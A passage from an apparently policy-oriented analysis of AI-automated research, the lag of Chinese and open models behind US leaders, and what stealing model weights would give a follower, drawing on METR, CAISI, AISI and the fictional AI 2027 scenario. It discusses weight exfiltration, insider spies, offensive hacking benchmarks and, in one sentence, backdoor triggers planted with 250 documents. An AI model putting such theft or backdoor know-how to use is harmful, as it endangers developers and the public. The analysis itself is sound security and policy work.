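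Davidson changed his mind much less about the other two. A doubling of progress is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but chips could still become the limit a little later. Some of the recent progress also came from discoveries such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which made improvements easier to find. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

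Cotra is more worried, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks METR considered, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR ruled them out.

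In Field and colleagues' 2025 interviews, which predate the new measurements, most participants expected AI to gradually get better at AI development, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence, but they may also be more inclined to believe their own work is important.

Toner's centre at Georgetown found a similar division at a workshop it held in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), warned that new data might not resolve the dispute, because the participants had different assumptions about how research works. For example, if AI writes nearly all the code, people who expect bottlenecks can predict that the remaining human tasks will soon limit progress, while those who expect an explosion can take it as a sign that those tasks will be automated next.

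Measurements of the pace of progress are harder to reinterpret, and some people have changed their minds because of them. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, although METR said it would not be surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

It is well established that AI now does a large share of the work at leading developers, and the rise in tasks that AI completes unaided at OpenAI makes it very likely that researchers get more done. It is less certain how much faster the models improve as a result. The companies collected nearly all of the internal data themselves, and the only comparably detailed outside assessment covers one company and relies on non-public evidence. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor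 its measurements, which would help if they can publish enough of their findings.

If METR's central estimate is right, six months of Anthropic's work now produces about as much progress as a year did before. That roughly twofold speed-up is substantial, but much smaller than the fivefold one in Banerjee's example of a stolen GPT-8, where six months equalled 30 months.

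## Whether the gap between leaders and followers is widening

If automated research were already ending catch-up, followers should have started falling further behind around the end of 2025, when METR thinks Anthropic's progress became about twice as fast. Their lag in months mostly hasn't grown. But the usual measurements are slow to show a change of pace and leave out unreleased models, and a month of lead may now be worth more than before.

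### The lag in months

Three organisations have estimated the gap for more than one period. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones on its capability index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The same month, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

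| Comparison | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Chinese and American models, general ability (CAISI) | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | 6 to 10 months (January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (April to June 2026) |

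Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is lenient towards open models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If they had required it to have the higher central score, the lag would have been six months.

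The difference in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best scores rise by 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of the gap was about 7 points. The newer estimate has a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11 points, so it is unclear whether the gap grew.

The gap has also varied widely around the earlier average. On WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual problems, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Yet DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

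CAISI estimated each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. On CAISI's ability scale, each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

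The Decoder pointed out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. It also suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. But CAISI's next evaluation found a shorter lag, with GLM-5.2 matching a model only six months older. The two evaluations cover different developers, and both measure the lag when a model has just come out, which is when it is shortest. The timing of releases could easily explain a change from eight months to six.

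AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI also uses longer simulations, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI treats this wider gap as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

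The wider gap on long tasks matters because these tasks are probably closer to what an automated researcher has to do. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives some evidence that this gap may be closing. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's long attack scenarios. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 had solved some by the summer. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly better at keeping a long operation going and recovering from setbacks.

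### Slow to register a change of pace

All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The calendar lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, and the two are equal only while the pace of progress is steady.

Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader suddenly doubles its pace, and the follower keeps its old pace. For the next four months the measured lag stays at four months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. Eight months after the speed-up, the measured lag is six months, but the follower would need twelve months to reach the leader's current level.

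If Anthropic sped up in October 2025 and its followers did not, measurements from spring 2026 would show only a small increase in the gap. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, which is consistent with such a speedup but also with no change in the gap.

### How the choice of test affects the gap

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, looked level with the best American models on some tests and well behind on others. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Across the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

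K3 did much worse in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When asked to exploit 41 known software flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the best models did for about 20. These results come from only a few tests. Chris McGuire, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, took them to mean that K3 was about six months behind in hacking. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

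One reason for such differences is that developers can tune their models to well-known tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek's technical paper gave a larger gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI, whose evaluations include unpublished tests, put the gap at eight months. Z.ai similarly placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

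Private tests may also show larger gaps just because they are harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 7 percentage points below GPT-5.5 on a public software test and 34 points below it on CAISI's private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both tests. The larger gap on the private test therefore may not mean that DeepSeek tuned its model for public tests, since OpenAI presumably has no less reason to do the same.

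Unusual tests are another way to limit tuning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months at interpreting photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

Easy tests make followers look closer to leaders than they are, because no model can score above 100 percent. RedMonk (2026) reports that models effectively solved GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024 DeepSeek had matched Claude Sonnet's score of about 96 percent, but the test could no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

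News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 percent behind American ones in June, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of around 3 percent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its reported trend fits the earlier figures.

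A small percentage gap in test scores can still mean a lag of several months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models in June using the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best model, Fable 5, scored 60, a gap of 15 percent, although GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. Bloomberg's figure for the same month was 6 percent, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

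In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed was predicting a lag in months, so the warning does not contradict China Daily's percentage.

The lag of open models is a poor measure of the lag of Chinese models, because Google and OpenAI have released some open models and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average is more than twice the three-month lag it found for open models over much the same period. The distinction matters less now that the best open models are usually Chinese.

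### Models the leaders hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing in 2023. CAISI's comparison in May covered only publicly released models, so it left out Mythos Preview.

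CAISI did include Mythos Preview in its July report. The table gives percentage scores, with GLM-5.2 as the follower.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| School competition mathematics | 98 | 96 | 99 | 95 |

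In exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 was about 19 points behind the best public model in the table but 36 points behind Mythos Preview, so a comparison of public models would have missed almost half of the gap. Public models were much closer to Mythos Preview on other tasks. GPT-5.5 did better than it on the puzzles and almost as well at rewriting programs. Anthropic's restrictions kept Mythos Preview from followers, but they could buy access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as good at much of this work. The mathematics scores are all so high that they barely distinguish the models.

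Even a model that eventually goes on sale gives its developer a head start while it is private. Suppose a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases an equal one four months after that release. The public lag is four months, but if the follower also kept its model private for a month, it was actually six months behind.

If leaders keep each new model private for the same length of time before releasing it, the true gap is larger than the public one, but the delay does not make it grow. If they start keeping models private for longer, the true gap can widen while the public one stays the same. Epoch AI acknowledges that unreleased models may make its estimate too low.

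### A steady lag and a growing gap

METR's time horizon gives one way to convert a lag into a difference in ability. If the time horizon doubles every D months, a leader that is L months ahead can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as its follower can. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months in early 2025, and its latest estimate is 3.6 months.

| Lag | Leader's advantage if task length doubles every 7 months | Leader's advantage if it doubles every 3.6 months |
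|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |

If a follower had stayed four months behind throughout, the tasks it could do would have gone from two thirds as long as the leader's to less than half as long. To stay at two thirds, it would have had to shorten its lag to about two months. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, which he thought was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, "but the months are denser now".

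The gap in ability can grow while the lag in time shrinks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The midpoints of AISI's ranges for the lag of open models are eight months in 2025 and five and a half in 2026. If the doubling time really fell that much, then at those midpoints the leader's advantage in task length grew from 2 times to about 2.3 times.

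But AISI's newer estimate covers the whole period since late 2024. If task length was already doubling every 4.7 months in 2025, the leader's advantage that year was a factor of about 3.3, and it has shrunk since. So we can't yet tell whether open models are falling further behind in hacking or catching up.

Epoch AI's index shows no sign of a growing gap either. Its best scores have risen at a constant rate since September 2024, so a four-month lag amounts to as many points now as it did then. Task length is arguably the better measure for this question, because an AI system that can work alone for longer can take over more of a research project.

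### Why a shortage of chips could widen the gap later

The developers of the best Chinese models have had far fewer chips than the American leaders. This gap may grow if Huawei falls further behind Nvidia, as the forecast Anthropic cites suggests. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge, said in an article carried by Egypt Independent that Chinese AI developers cannot get enough domestic chips because American restrictions also limit what Chinese chipmakers can produce. By mid-2026, the United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, which is two generations old, but China had not officially allowed companies to import it.

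Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in the summer because it lacked computing power. Kyle Chan told Congress in April that limited capital, as well as export controls, kept Chinese startups short of computing power.

So far, Chinese developers have made up for much of this by using their chips efficiently. Epoch AI's data suggest that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, which CAISI considers V4 Pro's equal, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. V4 Pro came out eight months after GPT-5. At the historical rate, better methods would have halved the computing power needed in that time, so DeepSeek did considerably better than the trend. Distillation may explain part of the difference.

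Predicting that the compute shortage will soon stop Chinese laboratories is therefore risky. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that they were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder notes that Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 days later. Early assessments put K3 level with Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so SemiAnalysis was not strictly wrong.

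The shortage could still hurt more as automation advances, because AI researchers need chips to run as well as for their experiments.

### What future measurements could settle

A growing gap between the United States and China would not by itself show that automated research had ended catch-up, because the chip shortage could also cause it. Measures against distillation could too, if the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is right that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

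American followers with plenty of chips provide a cleaner test, because export controls can't explain their lag. In April, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored about as high on Epoch AI's index as the best models released in February. If Meta and other well-equipped rivals fell from a couple of months behind to six or more while the leader kept its best research models to itself, the case that leads compound would be much stronger. The case would be stronger still if the lag grew over several generations of models and on private tests, and especially if it grew in the skills needed for AI research.

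The catch-up critique would gain support if followers stayed four to eight months behind, or came closer, while the leaders' progress kept accelerating and they released less of their work. That would mean followers were speeding up too, without relying on the leaders' newest models.

Both sides have some support if the lag in months stays the same while the difference in ability grows, as happens in the two-developer model when the follower is equally fast and r is above 1.

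Comparing open models with Mythos Preview gives an earlier check. If open models are still four to seven months behind in hacking, one of them should have matched Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026. AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in ability. If the best open models tested this winter still fall well short of Mythos Preview, the lag in hacking has grown.

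## What a stolen research model would give a follower

A follower that cannot buy access to the leader's best research model could steal the weights and run the model itself. In the example of the stolen GPT-8, Banerjee assumes that the thief's research would then speed up as much as the leader's. That is optimistic for the thief, which would get the weights without the leader's chips, training methods or internal tools, while the leader kept improving its model.

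### What the copy can and cannot do

A thief with suitable chips immediately gets a model as good as the original. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the thief can run the model and train it further without doing any more research. The weights also reveal some of the methods used to build it.

A thief can learn much more from the model than a paying customer can, because they can run it on their own machines without usage limits and record its full reasoning and the exact probabilities behind each answer. They could then distil the model into smaller ones that suit their chips.

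But the file doesn't contain the training data, or the practice problems and grading systems that developers use for reinforcement learning. It also lacks the software that lets many copies start experiments, share results and check each other's work. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, each automated programmer is on average equivalent to about eight copies of a model working together. A thief with only the weights would have to work out for itself how to make the copies work together.

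The stolen model could help with this, since it is presumably an excellent programmer. In *AI 2027*, the thief has a mixture of chips that are hard to connect, and some of them don't work with Nvidia's software. The thief uses the stolen model to work on the problem, and within about a month its chips run almost as efficiently as the American developers' chips. This seems plausible, because a computer can easily measure whether a change makes the chips run faster, and models are best at tasks with checkable results. Rebuilding the leader's training methods would take longer, since the thief would need to train models to find out what works.

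### Research with a tenth of the chips

The number of automated researchers a thief can run depends on its chips. In the scenario, the leading developer in June 2027 uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its research model and 25 percent for experiments. The table compares this leader, whose total computing power is set at 100 units, with a thief that has the same model and 10 units.

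| | Leader | Thief that divides its chips the same way | Thief that runs as many copies as the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Used to run copies | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Number of copies | 250,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Used for experiments | 25 | 2.5 | 4 at most |

The thief would have to use 60 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies, as many as the leader. Even if it used all the rest for experiments, it could run less than a sixth as many experiments as the leader and would have nothing left for training the next model or serving customers.

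Running 25,000 copies would still give the thief an enormous research staff, compared with Moonshot's roughly 300 employees. But the thief would gain no chips for experiments, and running the copies would use some of the chips it has. Chips were already scarce before anyone had automated researchers to run. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

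How much the extra researchers would help depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from company data. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, assumes that it can replace them only to a limited extent. It estimates that if an AI system made coding about 100 times as fast, training methods would improve only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. If this is right, the thief's shortage of chips for experiments matters more than its smaller number of copies.

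A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips, divided the same way, would have a tenth of the researchers and a tenth of the experiments. It would probably make more than a tenth of the progress, because a larger research effort duplicates more work. For instance, if progress grows with the square root of research effort, the thief would progress at almost a third of the leader's pace.

A shortage of chips also makes stealing the weights more attractive. Training a leading model from scratch may take more computing power than a follower can spare, even if it knows exactly how to do it. Running a few thousand copies takes much less. A follower therefore gains the most from theft if it has too few chips to train such a model quickly but enough to run many copies.

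### How quickly the copy ages

Suppose the leader's research is five times as fast as it used to be, and a thief needs two months to put a stolen model to use. In those two months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in ten, so the stolen model is ten months behind at the old pace by the time the thief can use it. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so the thief would start further behind the leader than followers have usually been.

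At the doubled pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, the same two months would age the copy by only four months. Copying the file also takes time. If it takes three months while research moves at the fivefold pace, that adds 15 months, and the copy is 25 months old by former standards when the thief first uses it.

In *AI 2027*, the leader updates its research model every day, so a stolen copy starts going out of date immediately. Real developers don't yet update their main models daily, but they can improve an existing model much faster than they can train a new one.

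A stolen model can still be very valuable as it goes out of date. If the leader works at five times the old pace, a follower six months behind is missing what would once have been 30 months of progress. A stolen copy that takes two months to put to use cuts those 30 months to ten, so the thief gains 20 months of progress. At the old pace, the same theft would have gained the thief four months.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

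The scenario follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. In mid-2026, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government starts merging its companies' research into a single project led by DeepCent.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. Chinese intelligence has to decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that may be harder to steal. Agent-1 initially makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (improvement in training methods) 50 percent faster than it would be without AI. *AI 2027* estimates that stealing Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by almost as much.

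In AI 2027, China waits before stealing a model from OpenBrain. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the company's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps the model private, but Chinese spies inside the company know about it, and China steals the weights in February. OpenBrain detects the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks against DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks.

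In March, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, makes its algorithmic progress four times as fast as it would be without AI. The multiple rises to ten in June and 25 by August. Meanwhile, DeepCent has deployed Agent-2 and trained it further, and its AI systems speed up its own algorithmic progress tenfold. DeepCent is now only two months behind, but is working at about half OpenBrain's pace. In the scenario, it is slower mainly because of chips, since it has 10 percent of the world's computing power for AI and OpenBrain has 20 percent.

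The theft therefore cuts DeepCent's lag from about six months to two, but the capability gap still grows. In the six months before the theft, OpenBrain's research ran at 1.5 to 3 times its unaided pace, so DeepCent was behind by 9 to 18 months of unaided progress. In the two months before August, the speed-up rises from 10 to 25 times, so a two-month lag equals 20 to 50 months of unaided progress.

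Aschenbrenner expected such a theft to wipe out the American lead. *AI 2027* takes the threat of theft very seriously and gives the thief some advantages, but the American lead survives. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power, while the leading Chinese developers today have far less than half that of their American competitors. A spy also sends China the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, in addition to the stolen weights. After the United States catches the last spy in August, DeepCent has to train its own models, and *AI 2027* expects the gap to grow.

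These numbers are all guesses, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say their forecast relies substantially on intuition. But a real company may now be getting a speed-up not far from the one Agent-2 provides. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled, Cotra's calculation implies that the company's methods are improving two to three times as fast as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Someone who stole Anthropic's best internal model today might therefore get a research tool roughly comparable to Agent-2.

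### Whether one theft is enough

The two-developer model can show how long the benefit of a theft lasts. Suppose the thief needs two months to get its copy running, then does research at half the leader's speed and learns nothing more from the leader. When the copy starts running, the thief would need four months to reach the level the leader has at that point, and this lag grows by a month every month. Four months after the theft, the lag is six months, about the same as for many followers now.

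On the day its copy started running, a thief with a tenth of the leader's research speed would already need 20 months to reach the level the leader had reached by then. Spillovers would slow both declines, so these numbers exaggerate how quickly the benefit disappears. They still suggest that a thief with few chips gets a one-time boost and then starts falling behind again.

The copy may still be able to improve itself. If r is above 1, the thief's research would accelerate as the leader's did, but later and more slowly. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, China eventually has a superintelligent AI too, though it is less capable than the American one and has less computing power. One theft may therefore be enough for a state that wants a very powerful system and can wait for it, but not for one that wants to catch up with the leader and keep pace.

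To stay close, the thief would probably have to steal each new generation of models. This would be difficult if spying speeds up much less than research, as Kokotajlo expected. If each theft takes six months to prepare, the thief can steal every generation when the leader produces one every six months, but only one in six when the leader produces one every month.

The leader will also improve its security after the first theft. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres, so copying Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. Real models may be smaller, which would make this defence less effective.

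Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, later explained in an online comment, posted as romeo, why China doesn't steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. He agreed that a second theft was very plausible and called the decision a toss-up. He reasoned that OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another theft harder and slower, and that China, only two or three months behind throughout 2027, would gain too little to justify the extra difficulty and delay.

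Dean's second reason follows from the same arithmetic as the catch-up critique. If DeepCent is two months behind and copying the file takes three months, it will have built an equally good model before it finishes stealing one. But this assumes the lag stays at two months. If DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace, it will fall further behind, and a second theft will become worthwhile.

### Weights compared with know-how

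A thief can also steal what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Some are for training a model, and others are for improving it afterwards or running it more efficiently. The thief gains a "generative advantage" because it can apply these insights to every model it builds from then on.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made language models far more useful as assistants. A developer that had stolen the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained, although the theft would not have given it a working model.

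A thief needs chips, data and good engineers to benefit from a stolen insight. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal American methods, but Russia has little use for them because it has no notable AI project of its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the value of stolen insights varies more from thief to thief than the value of stolen weights does. That difference is smaller for a research model, because a thief that can run only a few copies gets a good assistant rather than a research staff.

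Insights also go out of date, some within weeks and others after years. Automated research would probably shorten their useful life by finding better methods sooner. But an insight can stay useful after the leader moves on to a new model. For example, a thief who learns how to halve the cost of training can apply that to its own next model.

Insights are much harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its researchers need to discuss their methods, write them down and use them in code. Participants in RAND's workshop warned that even some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

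*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, estimates that a thief could learn a useful share of a month's most important secrets from one kilobyte of text. Stealing the weights would mean copying about two terabytes. Dean puts the difference at about a million times, but his figures imply about two billion. He also estimates that around 1,000 employees of a leading company know many of its secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

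Automated research might make know-how easier to steal. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at Toner's centre at Georgetown, discussed this in his congressional testimony, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026). He gives the example of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to make advanced chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that exists mainly in engineers' heads. As companies adopt AI agents, they write down more of this knowledge for the agents to use, and hackers can then steal those records.

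This would apply especially to an AI company whose agents do most of its research. Much of what the company knows would be in the agents' code, notes and records of experiments. A thief that took these files along with the weights would have less to work out for itself.

On the other hand, a company with automated researchers needs to tell fewer people its secrets. Dean expects the number of employees with broad access to fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 in 2027, which would give foreign intelligence services fewer people to recruit. Even so, he thinks at least one of the 200 would probably be a spy or under coercion.

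### Whether stolen technology has closed gaps before

An extensive network of East German informants in West Germany sent back industrial secrets throughout the 1970s and 1980s. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the flow of this information to estimate that, without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

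Even with the espionage, West Germany was 3.6 times as productive as East Germany at the end of the Cold War, according to a summary of an earlier draft published by ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank. Combining the two figures suggests that the ratio would have been about 4.2 without the espionage. According to the same draft, the information was worth an estimated 500-plus times what East Germany spent on getting it, so stealing technology can be an excellent investment even if the country doesn't catch up.

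Two other findings suggest that a stolen research model could help a follower more than most secrets helped East Germany. Most of the gains came from relatively few pieces of high-quality information, and the gains were particularly large in industries where East Germany was closer to the West German level. China's best AI developers are only months behind the leaders, so they should be able to make good use of a stolen model.

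Research on weapons suggests that theft helps less. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, dispute the idea that countries can catch up cheaply by copying the leaders. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, but modern weapons are far more complex. China was still struggling to match American fighter jets long after it had obtained many of the designs for the F-35.

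A modern aircraft is hard to copy from stolen plans, partly because it has to be almost perfect. Andrea and Mauro Gilli explain in War on the Rocks that extremely minor mistakes can make the whole system fail or leave it vulnerable to enemy countermeasures. Engineers find and fix these problems through years of testing, and someone who steals the plans still has to do much of that work. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, they argued that China would not reach military superiority by theft.

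Unlike the plans for an aircraft, a model's weights are the finished product. The thief doesn't have to manufacture anything, and each copy works as well as the first. The difficulties that Gilli and Gilli describe would therefore matter little for using the stolen model, and much more for building a better one. Even then, the model could help with the engineering, which no stolen aircraft can do. Followers have also reproduced new training methods within months, so AI seems easier to imitate than fighter jets.

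### How much China would want the weights

In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026, Lohn questioned whether China has the same goal as American AI companies. American developers want to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, partly because they hope it will improve itself and give them a runaway advantage. Lohn thinks China is instead trying to get as many people as possible to use its technology. It offers free models that are good enough for many purposes and cheaper to develop.

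He described China's incentives to steal American AI as mixed. China blocks American AI services, and at the time of his testimony it had not bought any of the advanced chips the United States had recently allowed it to import. He suggested that the government may fear depending on technology that could be cut off in a crisis. It may also worry that foreign models carry their designers' political views or hidden triggers. Researchers have planted such triggers in models using as few as 250 documents. A stolen model could have them too, which would be a serious problem for a thief that wanted it to write code and train successor models.

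Lohn also said China's reasons to steal were becoming stronger. The best models now give an advantage in hacking, and the companies that build them have lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. China also had no access to Mythos Preview, and Lohn told the commission that if it wanted to know what the model could do, "they have to steal it".

Alibaba's use of Claude to develop its own models and Tang Jie's interest in AI self-improvement at Z.ai suggest that at least some Chinese developers are in the same race as American ones. Intelligence services may have different priorities, but if they stole a model for its hacking skills, Chinese developers could use the same copy for research.

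## What delaying a theft buys and what it costs

### The value of three months

The two-developer model can help quantify a delay. The leader starts automated research in month 0 and the follower in month 6. In month 12, the leader finishes an AI model that the follower's government wants to steal. The follower gets a copy of that AI model the same day if security is weak, or in month 15 if security is stronger.

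To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the follower can use the copy at once, that the copy raises the follower's software to the leader's month-12 level, and that nothing else leaks. These assumptions favor the thief, since a real copy would take time to set up and would come without the leader's training methods.

The table shows how far ahead the leader is in month 18. With steady progress, r is 1 and software doubles every six months. With accelerating progress, r is 1.4.

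| | Theft in month 12 | Theft in month 15 | No theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, equal follower | Level | 3 months, 1.4 times | 6 months, 2 times |
| Accelerating progress, equal follower | Level | 3 months, 4.5 times | 6 months, 11 times |
| Accelerating progress, follower with half the research rate | 6 months, 4.5 times | 9 months, 7.5 times | 24 months, 38 times |

The delay adds three months to the calendar lead in every row, but its effect on capability varies. An equal follower's software in month 18 is 1.4 times worse than it would have been without the delay if progress is steady, and 4.5 times worse if progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips for experiments pushed r down to 0.6, the software would be only 1.2 times worse.

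A three-month delay hurts the slower follower less, leaving its software 1.7 times worse, because it would have done less with the extra time. But this follower gains the most from the theft, which cuts its lag from 24 months to six or nine. The stolen file also stays useful to it for longer, because it would need until month 30 to build the same model itself, while an equal follower would do so by month 18. A long delay can therefore protect more of the leader's advantage against the slower follower.

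These results assume that the thief ends up with the month-12 model, as it would if a limit on outgoing data slowed the copying. If the defences keep the thief out for three months and then fail, it can take the newest model. An equal follower then catches up in month 15. The follower with half the research rate is three months behind in month 18, compared with six if it had stolen the older model in month 12. Delaying a break-in can therefore reduce the leader's later lead, unless the leader uses the three months to do something that lasts.

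### Reaching a threshold in time

A delay is worth much more if it lasts until the leader has fully automated its research. Suppose full automation makes research five times as fast, the thief is as well equipped as the leader, and spillovers close a quarter of the gap between them each month. If a three-month delay ends six months before the leader automates, spillovers will have cut the thief's lag to less than a month by the time automation arrives. Because research is then five times as fast, that lag equals about three months of progress at the old pace. If the delay ends just as the leader automates, the thief is still three months behind, which equals 15 months of progress at the old pace.

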